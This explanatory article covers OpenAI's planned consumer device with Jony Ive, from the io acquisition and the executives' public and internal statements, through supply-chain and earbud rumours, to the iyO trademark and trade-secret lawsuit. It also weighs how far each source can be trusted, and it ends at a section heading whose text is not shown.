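# What OpenAI showed and shipped of its consumer device in 2026

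## How OpenAI came to be building a device

By early December 2026, OpenAI had sold one hardware product, a $230 keypad for programmers named Codex Micro. The press had not reported any unveiling of the companion device that OpenAI is developing for consumers with the designer Jony Ive. In October the company was still describing its plans to a federal court in general terms, as "a new family of devices designed for the AI era", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026).

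### Ive, io and LoveFrom

Ive, a British-American designer born in London in 1967, became known at Apple, where he rose to chief design officer and helped design the iMac, iPod, iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch. He now leads LoveFrom, an independent design firm that has also worked for Ferrari and Airbnb. *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* (Forlini and Herrera, 2026) put the firm's San Francisco staff at 50 to 60 people.

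In September 2023, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Jony Ive had met with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about an AI device. Confino (2023) followed up the story for Fortune in *Blockbuster report of OpenAI's talks with iPhone designer Jony Ive*. That December, Gurman (2023) reported in *OpenAI calls in Apple's iPhone design boss* that Tang Tan, an executive who was leaving Apple, would join Ive's design firm, LoveFrom, to work on the project.

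OpenAI published its own account, *A letter from Sam & Jony*, on 21 May 2025. In it, Altman and Ive (2025) wrote that they had begun collaborating two years earlier and had come to need "an entirely new company". That company was io Products, which Ive founded in 2024 with Tan, Scott Cannon and Evans Hankey. At Apple, Tan had run iPhone product design and Hankey had been head of industrial design. io raised $225 million from investors including Emerson Collective, the firm of Laurene Powell Jobs, who later interviewed Ive and Altman on stage about the device.

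The letter announced that io would merge into OpenAI. OpenAI would pay about $6.5 billion, all in stock, for a company that was roughly a year old and had no products on the market. On 9 July 2025 Altman and Ive added a note that the merger was complete. By then OpenAI had stopped using the name "io" for a time, because a judge had issued a temporary restraining order against its use in June, Fortune (2025) reported. The order came out of a lawsuit by iyO, an audio-device startup with a similar-sounding name.

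OpenAI bought io but not LoveFrom, which stayed independent. *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) mixes up the two firms by calling io Ive's "design studio". io's staff became OpenAI's hardware group, which by July 2026 had more than 400 people, all full-time OpenAI employees. They work in the old io building in San Francisco's Jackson Square, across town from headquarters. LoveFrom supplies design services and sets the look of the whole product family, and Ive leads the project without being an OpenAI employee. Forlini and Herrera saw a risk that having several organizations shape one product would lead to clashing visions and lost efficiency. When Ive talks about dates in public, he speaks as an outside designer, presumably without the authority to commit OpenAI to anything.

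Altman's explanation for wanting a device, given on OpenAI's podcast in June 2025, was that today's computers were designed for a world without AI. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since most people reach ChatGPT through phones and operating systems that Apple and Google control. Quartz read the io purchase as an attempt to own the software, the hardware and the user's experience together before anyone else did. Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Fortune a year later that OpenAI was "being forced to build hardware" to get more control over how people use its models.

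### What Altman and Ive said in 2025

The acquisition announcement came with a promotional video of the two men embracing and drinking espresso in a San Francisco café. It included the line "We look forward to sharing our work with you next year," which Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026) recalled eight months later. The line was OpenAI's first public promise about the device, and it was a modest one, since the company could keep it just by holding an event.

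Altman went much further the same day on an internal OpenAI staff call, which The Wall Street Journal reviewed. According to MacRumors' *Details Leak About Jony Ive's OpenAI Device Set for 2026 Release*, he and Ive described a pocket-sized device with no screen that would be aware of its user's surroundings and life. It would be a "third core device" alongside a laptop and a phone, kept in a pocket or on a desk. It would not be a phone or glasses, and Ive was not keen on wearables. Altman, who had tried a prototype at home, called it "the coolest piece of technology that the world will have ever seen". He also wanted secrecy so that competitors could not copy the approach before launch. Quartz, citing the Journal, reported that Altman called the device a "companion" and spoke of a "family of devices", with the first version to ship by the end of 2026.

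On the same day in May, the public heard that OpenAI would *share* something in 2026, while the staff heard that it would *ship* something that year. Shipping is much harder because it requires a finished design, a factory, a supply of parts and stock ready for customers. The io team had already begun talking to suppliers about scaling up, but OpenAI had never manufactured a consumer product.

The figure of 100 million units also comes from the call. Altman wanted to reach that number "faster than any company has ever shipped 100 million of something new before", which is a goal about speed once sales begin. Neither MacRumors nor Quartz reported a target date or suggested that he expected to sell 100 million devices in 2026. He also told employees that the io deal could add $1 trillion to OpenAI's value, so he had reason to make the prospects sound large.

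In the autumn, the Financial Times reported that the device might be palm-sized and screenless and might respond to both sound and sight, but that OpenAI still had critical problems to solve which could delay the launch. *Legendary Apple designer Jony Ive wants to fix our relationship* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) covers both that report and Ive's appearance with Altman the same week at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference. Ive said that his team had come up with 15 to 20 product ideas and that the challenge was to focus, which would be easy if only three of them were good. Altman added that hardware is hard, that new kinds of computer are hard to work out, and that "it will take a while", according to iPhone in Canada's *Jony Ive Says His OpenAI Devices Will 'Make Us Happy'—Not Addicted* (2025), which drew on Wired's report from the event. Neither man gave a specification or a date, although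 Altman had told staff five months earlier that a first device would ship by the end of 2026.

The last statement of the year came from the Powell Jobs interview, which took place in San Francisco on 20 November 2025 and went online four days later. Altman said that "finally, we have the first prototypes", although he had already tried one at home by the time of the May call. He probably meant a newer design, because in the same interview he described an earlier prototype that had excited the team but had given him no urge to pick it up and take a bite out of it. This was apparently Ive's test of a good design, and Altman said the newer version passed it. If the May prototype was the one they dropped, which neither man has confirmed, the design changed substantially after Altman gave his staff a shipping date.

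Powell Jobs then pressed them on timing. *OpenAI's Upcoming AI Device Might Arrive Sooner Than You Think* (eWeek, 2025) reports that when she asked whether people might see the device within five years, Ive answered "much sooner than that". When she suggested two years, he said, "I think even less than that." Taken literally, his answer allows any date up to November 2027, which is consistent with both the video's promise of a showing in 2026 and a product that doesn't go on sale until well into 2027.

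Journalists reported this in two different ways. Axios' *Jony Ive, Sam Altman* (2025) reported that Ive said the device would be *unveiled* within two years. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's first device is iPhone-level revolutionary* (2025) reported that Altman confirmed it would be *released* in less than two years. Axios was closer to the original exchange, in which Powell Jobs had asked when people would see the device.

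### Unveiling, taking orders and shipping

People often confuse unveiling a product with releasing it, and the difference matters because a company can do the two many months apart. An unveiling is OpenAI publicly showing or describing a product under its own name. In January 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company was on track to "unveil" its first device in the second half of the year, which did not commit it to a sale. Four days later, Axios' *OpenAI's "secret" new device is coming. Here's what we know so far* (2026) reported him as saying the device was scheduled to be "released" then. In July The Next Web's *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people who had spoken to Bloomberg, that OpenAI planned to unveil the device in 2026 and release it in 2027. On that schedule, OpenAI could unveil the device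 when Lehane said it would, even though no customer would have one by the end of 2026.

A company can take orders for a device long before delivering it. In November 2023, Humane, a startup founded by two former Apple employees, showed its AI Pin, a voice assistant that clips onto clothing, and began taking orders. Customers could pay for the pin before they could use it, when few people outside the company had tried it.

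Humane began shipping the AI Pin to paying customers in April 2024, about five months after it opened orders. Only then did the wider public learn that the device was slow and overheated in daily use. Reviews were poor, and in 2025 HP bought the company for $116 million and shut the product down. Writers most often compare OpenAI's device to the AI Pin, usually as a warning about AI gadgets in general. The comparison is at least as useful as a reminder to separate the unveiling date from the shipping date, because people reacting to an unveiling are judging a demonstration.

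### Statements, sworn filings and sourced reports

Nearly everything known about the companion device comes from what OpenAI has said, what people have told courts, or what unnamed sources have told reporters. How much each statement can be trusted depends on what it claims as well as who made it.

Altman and Ive's July 2025 statement that the io team had merged with OpenAI is strong evidence that it had, because they were reporting a finished transaction that they were in the best position to know about. Their May 2025 promise to share their work "next year" is good evidence of what they intended at the time but rather weak evidence of what would happen, since they made it in a promotional video and would have faced few consequences for missing the date.

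A sworn filing is riskier to get wrong, because the person who signs it does so under penalty of perjury and the other side's lawyers will look for mistakes. The sworn statement in the iyO case that OpenAI's first device would not ship before the end of February 2027 gives the firmest date anyone has put on the product, but it only rules out an earlier launch and does not promise one then. The statement also helped OpenAI, since a defendant trying to avoid a court order benefits from showing that its product is still far from the market. Most of what lawyers file is not sworn testimony. For example, OpenAI's October 2026 statement that it had "no need or desire for Apple's trade secrets" was an argument in the trade-secret lawsuit Apple had brought against it in July, and Apple's complaint is also argument.

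A sourced report is a news story that relies on unnamed people or leaked documents and that the company has not confirmed. One example is Bloomberg's July 2026 account, which described the device as a screen-free smart speaker with parts that move on their own. The Next Web noted that an OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment on it, which is little evidence for or against the account. Such reports can be right long before a company says anything. About twenty months before Ive and Altman published their letter, The Information reported that they were discussing a device. Reports can also be accurate about a plan that later changes. Nobody has seriously disputed that Altman told his staff the device would ship by late 2026, but OpenAI later said in a filing that it would not.

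Several outlets relied on the same sources, so the number carrying a report is a poor guide to its strength. The MacRumors and Quartz stories of May 2025 both rest on the Journal's review of one staff call, and the July 2026 articles in Fortune and The Next Web both rest on Bloomberg's sources. Forlini and Herrera, writing a week after Bloomberg, had their own source, who told them that OpenAI had settled the design of the first device. This is further evidence, separate from Bloomberg's, that the product was well advanced by the summer of 2026, but they too relied on Bloomberg for the moving parts and the speaker itself.

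## What Lehane said in January 2026 and what the reports added

On Monday 19 January 2026, during the World Economic Forum in Davos, Ina Fried of Axios interviewed Chris Lehane on stage at Axios House. Lehane runs OpenAI's policy work and Tang Tan heads its hardware group, but Lehane was speaking as an officer of the company, so his remarks are OpenAI's own statement.

### The exchange with Ina Fried

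Axios quoted Lehane in short fragments within its own sentences. He named "devices" as one of the big things coming from OpenAI in 2026 and told Fried that he would have news "much later in the year". He said the company was "on track" and "looking at something in the latter part" of 2026.

Axios put "unveil" outside the quotation marks, so the word is its summary of what Lehane meant. The summary is probably fair, since Axios also reported that he did not commit to the device going on sale in 2026. But the "something" in his own sentence could mean a demonstration, an announcement or the start of sales.

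Lehane called the latter part of the year the "most likely" timeline and said "we will see how things advance". That wording left him room to miss the date without breaking a promise.

Lehane declined to give any specifics about the product, including whether it would be a pin, an earpiece or something else, although rumours about earbuds had been circulating for a week. He also would not publicly repeat the target of shipping in late 2026, which Altman had given his staff eight months earlier. He may have been careful because the product was outside his department, but the schedule may also have been slipping. OpenAI later told a court that the device would not ship before the end of February 2027.

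The timing is imprecise. "Second half" means July to December, while "much later in the year", said in January, suggests autumn or after. Axios (2026) took the narrower reading in its AI+ newsletter the next morning, under the headline "OpenAI to debut first device in late 2026". "Debut" could mean either a first showing or a first sale.

### How "unveil" became "launch"

Some reporters distinguished between unveiling the device and selling it. In *OpenAI teases hardware unveil this year*, Hall wrote on the Apple news site 9to5Mac to expect "maybe not shipping hardware this year, but at least an unveiling". He added that this fitted industry reports of a 2027 launch. eWeek's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Timeline for Its First-Ever Hardware Reveal* (2026) noted that Lehane would not confirm that the device would go on sale in 2026.

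Within days, other reports blurred the difference between showing the device and selling it. Velasco, in *OpenAI's Mysterious Hardware Device Finally Has A Launch Timeframe*, wrote that OpenAI was "poised to bring its hardware to market" towards the end of the year. He kept both of Lehane's hedges and guessed that a shortage of memory chips might explain them. TechSpot dropped the hedges and wrote that the company "has confirmed that its first consumer device will launch later this year". That sentence is not plainly false, because "launch" can mean an unveiling, but most readers would take it to mean that they could buy the device.

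Quartz first wrote that OpenAI planned to "reveal" the device, then that Lehane had called 2026 the "most likely" release date. Axios made the same mistake of treating a reveal as a release in its 23 January follow-up, which used the phrase "scheduled to be released". The follow-up still described the timeline as only the "most likely" one, but it applied that hedge to a release and omitted the earlier point that Lehane had not committed to a sale.

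A more serious distortion came from combining Lehane's remarks with leaks from the same month. Saleem's headline for *OpenAI Says Its First Consumer AI Device*, a story on the hardware site Wccftech, ended with "Expects To Sell Up To 50 Million Units In The First Year". Anyone reading only the headline would think the forecast came from OpenAI, but the article credited the number to a Taiwanese newspaper.

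On 21 January, Nystedt (2026) relayed a media report that described earbuds called Sweetpea, an unveiling in September, and shipments of 40 to 50 million units in 2027. The report named Lehane as the source for nearly all of this, although Lehane had refused two days earlier to say whether the device was an earpiece. Nystedt's note appeared on an investment platform, where readers might well have traded on it.

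### Gumdrop, the first device of early January

At the start of January, before Davos, Taiwan's Economic Daily News reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had moved the order for its first device from Luxshare, a Chinese electronics manufacturer, to Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones. The sources said OpenAI did not want the device made in China and that Foxconn would build it in the United States or Vietnam for release in 2026 or 2027. TrendForce's *OpenAI Reportedly Shifts First AI Hardware Order from China's Luxshare to Foxconn* summarises the story.

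Benzinga's *OpenAI Shifts AI Hardware Manufacturing To Foxconn* (2026), published on 2 January, appears to relay the same report. It adds that the project was code-named Gumdrop and was still in the design phase. The product might be a smart pen or a compact audio device about the size of an iPod Shuffle, with a microphone and possibly a camera. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Benzinga's request for comment.

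South Korea's Chosun Daily also reported on the pen, citing industry sources for a pen-style device that combined handwriting, voice and ChatGPT. The Information reported that OpenAI was improving its audio models for an eventual personal device, with the next model due in the first quarter of 2026. It also described a wider range of possible products, including smart glasses and a smart speaker without a display. Of the January reports on the device's form, its report came closest to the speaker that the press described later in the year.

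### Sweetpea, the earbuds of 12 January

On 12 January, ten days after the Benzinga story, a different product was rumoured to be the first to launch. An anonymous tipster known as Smart Pikachu, who posts on the Chinese social network Weibo and on X, wrote that OpenAI's portable project was "a special audio product to replace Airpod" with the internal code name Sweetpea. The tipster began the post with "Hearing fresh detail" and later wrote "Now confirmed", but didn't name anyone who had confirmed it.

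The fullest account is Android Authority's *OpenAI could launch earbuds with an 'unseen before' design later this year* (2026). The tipster Smart Pikachu described a metal case that looks like an egg-shaped stone and holds two pill-shaped units, which sit behind the ears. The main processor would be a smartphone-type chip made with 2nm technology, the newest generation, with Samsung's Exynos line "most favored". A second, custom chip would let the wearer operate an iPhone by giving commands to Siri. The parts could cost OpenAI about as much as those of a phone. The tipster gave September as the release date and projected 40 to 50 million units in the first year.

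Smart Pikachu also posted a parts diagram, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's "Sweetpea" AI wearable allegedly takes aim at Apple's Airpods* reproduced. The diagram labels a window for reading electrical signals from muscles, a ceramic window that touches the skin, a main board with a lithium-ion battery, and a module that sends and receives ultrasound. These parts are unusual for earbuds and make the leak specific enough to check against a finished product. But a detailed drawing is not hard to invent, so the detail alone is little evidence that the leak is real.

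Smart Pikachu had called Exynos the favourite, which means that OpenAI had not yet chosen a chip, but Saleem's *OpenAI's "Sweetpea" Earbuds To Use Samsung's 2nm Exynos Chip* presented the choice as made and credited it to a report out of Taiwan. Saleem added that the earbuds would do most of their AI processing in the cloud and only some of it on the chip. He did not explain why OpenAI would want an expensive phone-class processor for that. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Just Gave a Big Clue* instead stressed that the processor could run AI tasks locally.

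The tipster's account was hard to reconcile with what OpenAI had told a court. MacRumors' *OpenAI on Track to Unveil First AI Device This Year* (2026) pointed out that filings from 2025 suggested the first product would not be a wearable. In November, 雷科技's *OpenAI首款硬件不是手机！果链深度参与，苹果烙印满满？* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's look back at the rumours, recalled Tan's statement in those filings that the prototype OpenAI was then discussing in public was neither an in-ear nor a wearable device. Units that hook behind the ear might not count as in-ear devices, but they would still be wearable.

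MacRumors suggested that the leak might concern a later product, which would remove the conflict. However, Smart Pikachu claimed that Ive's team had put the earbuds first. Altman said in November 2025 that the team had moved on from an earlier prototype, so plans could also have changed since Tan's statement. On balance, Tan's sworn account is better evidence about the first device than an anonymous post, though it only covers plans as of 2025.

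The tipster Smart Pikachu later revised the story, citing an OpenAI patent filing to say that the earbuds would be sold as Dime. Wccftech now expected them to "chronically underdeliver on the hype". Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI had delayed a more ambitious, smartphone-like device because memory prices had surged, and that audio earbuds could come out first, possibly in 2026. If so, some of the costly hardware in the January post may have belonged to the delayed device.

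### September and 50 million units

After Lehane's interview, several outlets added a second source for the release date and sales volume. TechSpot, citing Taiwan's Economic Daily News, reported that the device would be released globally in September 2026, that Foxconn would make it in Vietnam, and that first-year sales would be 40 to 50 million units. At the start of the month, the newspaper had given the release date only as "2026 or 2027" and had not ruled out manufacturing in the United States.

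The newspaper gave the same month and volume that Smart Pikachu had posted on 12 January. It may have got them from its own supply-chain contacts, or it may have repeated the post. If it repeated the post, the September date comes from a single anonymous source.

The volume is large for a first product. Entrepreneur compared it with ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, which is one pair of earbuds for every 16 to 20 users within a year. Unlike Altman's goal of 100 million, the figure looks like a production plan that suppliers would have to prepare for. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Benzinga's report that OpenAI's first device was still in the design phase on 2 January. Gumdrop and Sweetpea may have been at different stages, but a factory that has to make tens of millions of units from September needs a settled design long before then.

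In Nystedt's version, the forecast of 40 to 50 million units was for 2027. A first year that began in September 2026 would end in the autumn of 2027, so the two forecasts overlap but cover different periods.

### Foxconn, Luxshare and OpenAI's own manufacturing documents

A real agreement between OpenAI and Foxconn made the claim about Foxconn more plausible, but it covered data-centre hardware. OpenAI (2025) announced it on 20 November 2025. The companies would design racks for AI servers together, and Foxconn would make cabling, networking, cooling and power equipment in the United States. OpenAI got early access to the systems and an option to buy them, without committing to any purchase. The announcement does not mention a consumer device or Vietnam.

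The tipster Smart Pikachu wrote that Foxconn had orders to prepare for five OpenAI devices, not just earbuds, by the fourth quarter of 2028, with a home device and a pen still under consideration. According to The Decoder, Foxconn reportedly saw the work as a chance to recover after losing all its AirPods business to Luxshare.

The sources in Taiwan said the switch was meant to avoid China, which reveals little about how finished the design is. Wareable's *Supply chain rumors suggest OpenAI is moving production to Vietnam* took the move from a smaller manufacturer to a giant as a sign that the product had left the prototype stage, and concluded that a release in late 2026 was most likely. That inference is weak if Luxshare had taken over AirPods production, because it would already have been making far more than prototypes.

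OpenAI's *Request for Proposals (RFP) U.S. Hardware Manufacturing* (2026), published that month, invited American manufacturers to bid for work on consumer devices, robots and data centres. The consumer-device work ranges from circuit boards and tooling to final assembly, testing and packaging. Initial proposals were due in June 2026, vendor selection in March 2027 and joint planning in April 2027, although OpenAI expected some partnerships to start sooner.

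OpenAI gave itself ten years to bring a significant part of its manufacturing to the United States. On that schedule, an American factory would come too late for a product that customers could buy in 2026, so the first device would most likely be made abroad. This is consistent with the Vietnam rumour but does not confirm it.

王 (2026) reported on 19 November that Luxshare alone would assemble OpenAI's first device and also supply core components. The article, *OpenAI首款AI硬件或于年底启动出货 立讯精密等中国供应商参与*, appeared in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily and, like the earlier reports, relied on unnamed people in the supply chain. It contradicts the January claim that Foxconn had the whole order, so either the order moved back to Luxshare or one set of sources was wrong.

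### What Qualcomm's chief executive said

Fried also interviewed Cristiano Amon, chief executive of the chipmaker Qualcomm, at Axios House. Amon predicted that AI devices would take many forms, including jewellery and earbuds with cameras, and that most would use Qualcomm chips. He expected glasses to be the largest category. He said about 10 million pairs of AI glasses were already shipping each year, and he thought the rate could reach 100 million in 2026 or 2027.

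Asked whether OpenAI's device would contain a Qualcomm chip, Amon told Axios, "I will say we've been working with them." He said he was excited about the work, but that "they will talk about their device". Amon thus confirmed on the record that Qualcomm was working with OpenAI, which is more than anyone had done for Samsung. He did not say that the work was for the first device, or that OpenAI had chosen a Qualcomm chip for any product.

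Amon was no more specific in May, when he told Fortune's editor that there were "secret form factors" he could not discuss. He said Qualcomm was working with "pretty much all of them", which Roytburg (2026) explained as the AI companies trying to replace the smartphone, including OpenAI and Meta. A supplier benefits from hinting that it already works with all the interesting customers. His remarks weaken the Exynos claim a little, but OpenAI could be buying from both Qualcomm and Samsung for different products.

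### The January claims

The first three entries are what Lehane told Axios. The rest come from unnamed sources or an anonymous tipster, and OpenAI had confirmed none of them in January.

1. Unveiling: OpenAI was "on track" to unveil its first device in the second half of 2026. Lehane called this the "most likely" timeline and expected to have news "much later in the year".
2. Sale: Lehane did not commit to putting the device on sale in 2026.
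3. Form: Lehane declined to describe it.
4. Release, early version: 2026 or 2027, according to the Economic Daily News at the start of January.
5. Release, later version: September 2026, according to Smart Pikachu on 12 January and then the Economic Daily News.
6. Earbuds: the first device is Sweetpea, a pair of metal units worn behind the ears, according to Smart Pikachu.
7. Pen: the first device is a pen-style product, according to Chosun Daily. Other reports gave a possible pen the code name Gumdrop.
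8. Speaker and glasses: OpenAI's planned range may include a smart speaker without a display and smart glasses, according to The Information.
9. Chip: a 2nm processor, with Samsung's Exynos as the favourite, according to Smart Pikachu.
10. Maker: Foxconn replaces Luxshare, with production in Vietnam or the United States in the first Economic Daily News report and in Vietnam in the later one.
11. Volume: 40 to 50 million units in the first year, according to Smart Pikachu and the Economic Daily News.
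12. Range: Foxconn is to be ready to make five OpenAI devices by the fourth quarter of 2028, according to Smart Pikachu.

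## The iyO lawsuit and the February 2027 shipping date

On 9 February 2026, three weeks after Lehane spoke in Davos, OpenAI told a federal court in San Francisco that its first device would not reach customers before the end of February 2027. OpenAI was trying to persuade the judge that she did not need to rule quickly on a request from iyO, the startup that had sued over the name "io" the previous June. iyO wanted a longer-lasting order against OpenAI's use of the name.

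### What iyO sells and why the name mattered

iyO's main product is the iyO One, an earpiece that it calls an "audio computer". Mintz, the law firm that represents iyO, describes its client's product as a computer without a screen, keyboard or mouse, which people control by talking. The earpiece costs $999, and buyers have to go through a custom fitting and book an ear-cleaning appointment. iyO was taking pre-orders by May 2024, a year before OpenAI announced the io deal.

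iyO holds a federal trademark registration for its name. "IO" differs from it by one letter and sounds exactly the same. In an ordinary trademark case, a small newcomer borrows the name of a famous brand. iyO relied on a less common theory called reverse confusion, in which the newcomer is so much better known that customers of the older, smaller company think they are dealing with the newcomer. iyO said that the confusion had already scared off investors while it was trying to raise money.

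According to iyO's complaint, the company met in spring 2022 with Apollo Projects, an investment fund of Altman's, and with LoveFrom, and both turned it down. These meetings later counted against OpenAI because they made it hard to argue that the defendants had picked a similar name without knowing about iyO.

### The 2025 orders

iyO sued on 9 June 2025, less than three weeks after OpenAI published its video about io. On 20 June Judge Trina Thompson granted a temporary restraining order, and OpenAI took the name off its website and promotional material. Fortune (2025) reported that the trial would not start until January 2028, so an early order could settle the question of the name in practice long before a jury heard the case.

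On 11 July, two days after Altman and Ive announced that the merger was complete, iyO asked Thompson to hold OpenAI in contempt. She refused in September because iyO had not shown that a post on OpenAI's website broke her order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dodges Sanctions for Website Post in 'io' Trademark Suit* (2025).

At this stage of the case, Tan swore that the prototype Altman had praised in the video was "not an in-ear device, nor a wearable device". This helped OpenAI because customers are less likely to confuse two different kinds of product. In March 2026 OpenAI's lawyers made a similar claim about the product itself, writing that the company's "first hardware product will not be an in-ear device". This was a lawyers' argument rather than testimony, but it makes it less likely that the first device will be earbuds.

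OpenAI appealed the restraining order. Such orders normally last 14 days and cannot be appealed, but this one had run for months after a contested hearing, so the appeal judges agreed to review it. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the lawsuit was premature because io had not released or advertised a product and had no plans to do so for at least a year.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected this on 3 December 2025 in *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc* (2025). The judges wrote that trademark law covers advertising as well as sales, and that OpenAI had designed the May video to build anticipation for io's first product. They reasoned that even if the video was not an advertisement, io had a working prototype and would be competing with iyO soon enough for the case to go ahead. They also said the video confirmed a plan to release a product in 2026, but Altman and Ive had promised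 only to share their work that year.

The judges also read the restraining order as applying only to products sufficiently similar to iyO's audio computer, so OpenAI could still have used "io" for something unrelated. OpenAI told the Daily Journal (2025) that it would keep complying with the order "even as we disagree with the underlying claims". Rugolo called the ruling a victory for every startup that "refuses to be bullied by industry giants".

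### Welinder's declaration of 9 February 2026

The February filing included a declaration by Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president and general manager. Complex's *OpenAI's Mysterious Hardware Device Designed by Johnny Ive May Be Coming Sooner* (2026) quotes his statement that the first device "will not ship to customers before the end of February 2027". Welinder also said that OpenAI had not yet created packaging or marketing materials for it.

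Welinder said that OpenAI had reviewed its product names after it bought io and had "decided not to use the name 'io'", or "IYO", in any capitalization, to name, advertise, market or sell any AI hardware. Thompson later quoted the passage in *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

A hearing on a preliminary injunction, which would restrain OpenAI until the lawsuit ended, was due in April. OpenAI used the declaration to support its request that Thompson leave the existing order in place and move the hearing to January 2027, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped 'Io' Name* (2026). Its lawyers called an April hearing "both unnecessary and impractical".

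Journalists disagreed about whether the date was good or bad news. Complex reported in its headline that the device was coming "Sooner Than Later", while MacRumors covered the same filing under the headline *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026). The date was later than the target Altman had privately given his staff. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Drops 'io' Branding for Planned AI Hardware* described it as later than OpenAI's public timeline, but that timeline was for unveiling the device, so the two dates did not conflict.

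In a hoax the weekend before the filing, a Reddit post claimed that OpenAI had pulled a Super Bowl advertisement for the device. The post included a video of the actor Alexander Skarsgård wearing silver headphones and tapping a reflective puck. The video spread widely, and Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian shared it. OpenAI called it "totally fake", which is consistent with Welinder's statement that no marketing material existed.

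Some readers had already lost patience. The highest-rated comment under the MacRumors story predicted that the device would be "vaporware" and then "the Humane AI Pin 2.0". It had 28 votes on a site for Apple enthusiasts, so it is weak evidence of what the wider public thought.

### What the date ruled out

Welinder's statement ruled out delivering the device in 2026, including for Christmas. It also contradicted the rumour that Sweetpea would be OpenAI's first device and go on sale in September. The version Nystedt relayed, with an unveiling in September and shipments in 2027, was still possible.

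OpenAI could still unveil the device in 2026, as Lehane had said it would. It had no packaging in February, but it had plenty of time to prepare a demonstration by the autumn. It could also take orders that year, because Welinder's limit applied only to shipping.

OpenAI put the Codex Micro keypad on sale in July 2026, before the February 2027 date for its "first hardware device." Welinder was presumably referring to the consumer product that io had been developing, since his declaration dealt with io's planned hardware and its name.

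The late shipping date suited OpenAI in court. Judges grant preliminary injunctions to prevent harm before trial, and a product that nobody can buy for a year does not look like an urgent threat. Even a hearing in January 2027 would take place before the first sale. Welinder may therefore have chosen a cautious date.

Even so, his statement is much better evidence than the September rumour, because iyO's lawyers would have taken the declaration back to the judge if OpenAI had shipped the device that autumn.

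### The trade-secret claims

Thompson refused the delay on 10 March. She considered OpenAI insufficiently diligent because it had waited more than six months after acquiring io to request the delay, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Delay Trademark Suit After Abandoning 'Io' Name* (2026).

Three days later iyO amended its complaint to accuse the defendants of stealing trade secrets and added Tan as a defendant. The allegations centre on Dan Sargent, who had led design and manufacturing at iyO. iyO had already sued him in a California state court in July 2025 over his meetings with Tan. By then Sargent was working for Apple, Fortune (2025) reported, and Rugolo said iyO mainly wanted to hold accountable the people who had "preyed on him".

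MacTech (2026) published iyO's account. Tan pre-ordered an iyO One 11 days after iyO's TED talk came out in May 2024, and nine days later he contacted Sargent to arrange a dinner in early June. iyO alleges that in the days before the dinner, Sargent downloaded 33 secret files and exported 17 design files into formats iyO did not use, giving them meaningless names such as "grgrgege.x_t". iyO says Sargent has admitted bringing prototypes to show Tan.

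If the forensic details are right, they are strong evidence that Sargent copied files, but weaker evidence that Tan received them or that io used them in a product. OpenAI's claim that its first device does not go in the ear may help it here too, since drawings of an earpiece are less useful for designing something else.

OpenAI could lose more than a name under these claims. iyO asked for damages, court orders against the defendants, and a constructive trust over part of the $6.5 billion acquisition, which would treat some of io's value as iyO's property. OpenAI moved to strike or dismiss the amended complaint, and Thompson set a hearing for 28 July.

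### The April injunction

At the injunction hearing on 14 April, Thompson said she saw a "red flag" in OpenAI's promise about the name. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using 'io' Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026), the promise seemed to her to last only until January 2027, about a month before OpenAI might start shipping. The passage she later quoted from Welinder's declaration has no end date, so her concern probably came from the hearing date OpenAI had proposed.

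Anthony Viola, one of iyO's lawyers, argued that OpenAI had not given up "an ability to use a different variation of IYO", as Mintz recounts in *Judge Questions OpenAI's Position in Ongoing Trademark Dispute*. He had a point about the wording, since Welinder had ruled out only two spellings.

iyO had also found eight trademark applications, filed by a company called Weynorth Limited, for names very close to its own and covering computer hardware. When iyO asked for documents about Weynorth, OpenAI's side objected and did not say whether it had any connection with the company. Then, at the hearing, it announced that the applications had been abandoned four days earlier. Thompson declined to consider this because it came too late under the court's rules. She did not find that Weynorth was acting for OpenAI, but the defendants' knowledge of the withdrawal suggests some kind of link.

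Thompson granted the injunction on 23 April. OpenAI had argued that the dispute was moot because it had already dropped the name. But a defendant who voluntarily stops doing something must show it is "absolutely clear" that the conduct will not happen again, and Thompson ruled that Welinder's declaration did not meet this standard. She did not find that he had lied, and her doubts were about the name rather than the shipping date.

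She then considered the eight factors that courts in the western United States use to judge whether customers are likely to be confused. Six favoured iyO, some only slightly: the strength of its mark, the relatedness of the goods, the similarity of the names, the overlap in how the companies would sell, the evidence of actual confusion, and OpenAI's intent. The other two were neutral, including how carefully customers choose. OpenAI had argued on that factor that people who pay $999 and sit through a fitting are unlikely to buy the wrong thing.

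New evidence on confusion came from a consumer survey that iyO had commissioned. It found that 62.3 percent of respondents were confused, but only 24 percent after subtracting the control group's rate, which implies that about 38 percent of the control group were confused too. The lower figure is more meaningful, and it is still above the 15 percent that iyO gave as the usual threshold. OpenAI objected that the survey left out its name and logo, which real buyers would presumably see. It also pointed out that more than 35 percent of respondents had household incomes under $50,000 and were unlikely to buy a $999 device. These criticisms are reasonable, but OpenAI had not run its own survey, and Thompson did not think she had to decide at this stage whether iyO's method was sound.

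In weighing the harms, she reasoned that an injunction would hurt OpenAI little if it sincerely meant to avoid the name, and would protect iyO if it did not. The injunction bars OpenAI, Altman, Ive and io from using "io" for AI hardware while the lawsuit lasts, but it does not stop them from developing the device, or from showing or selling it under another name.

### The settlement and the missing name

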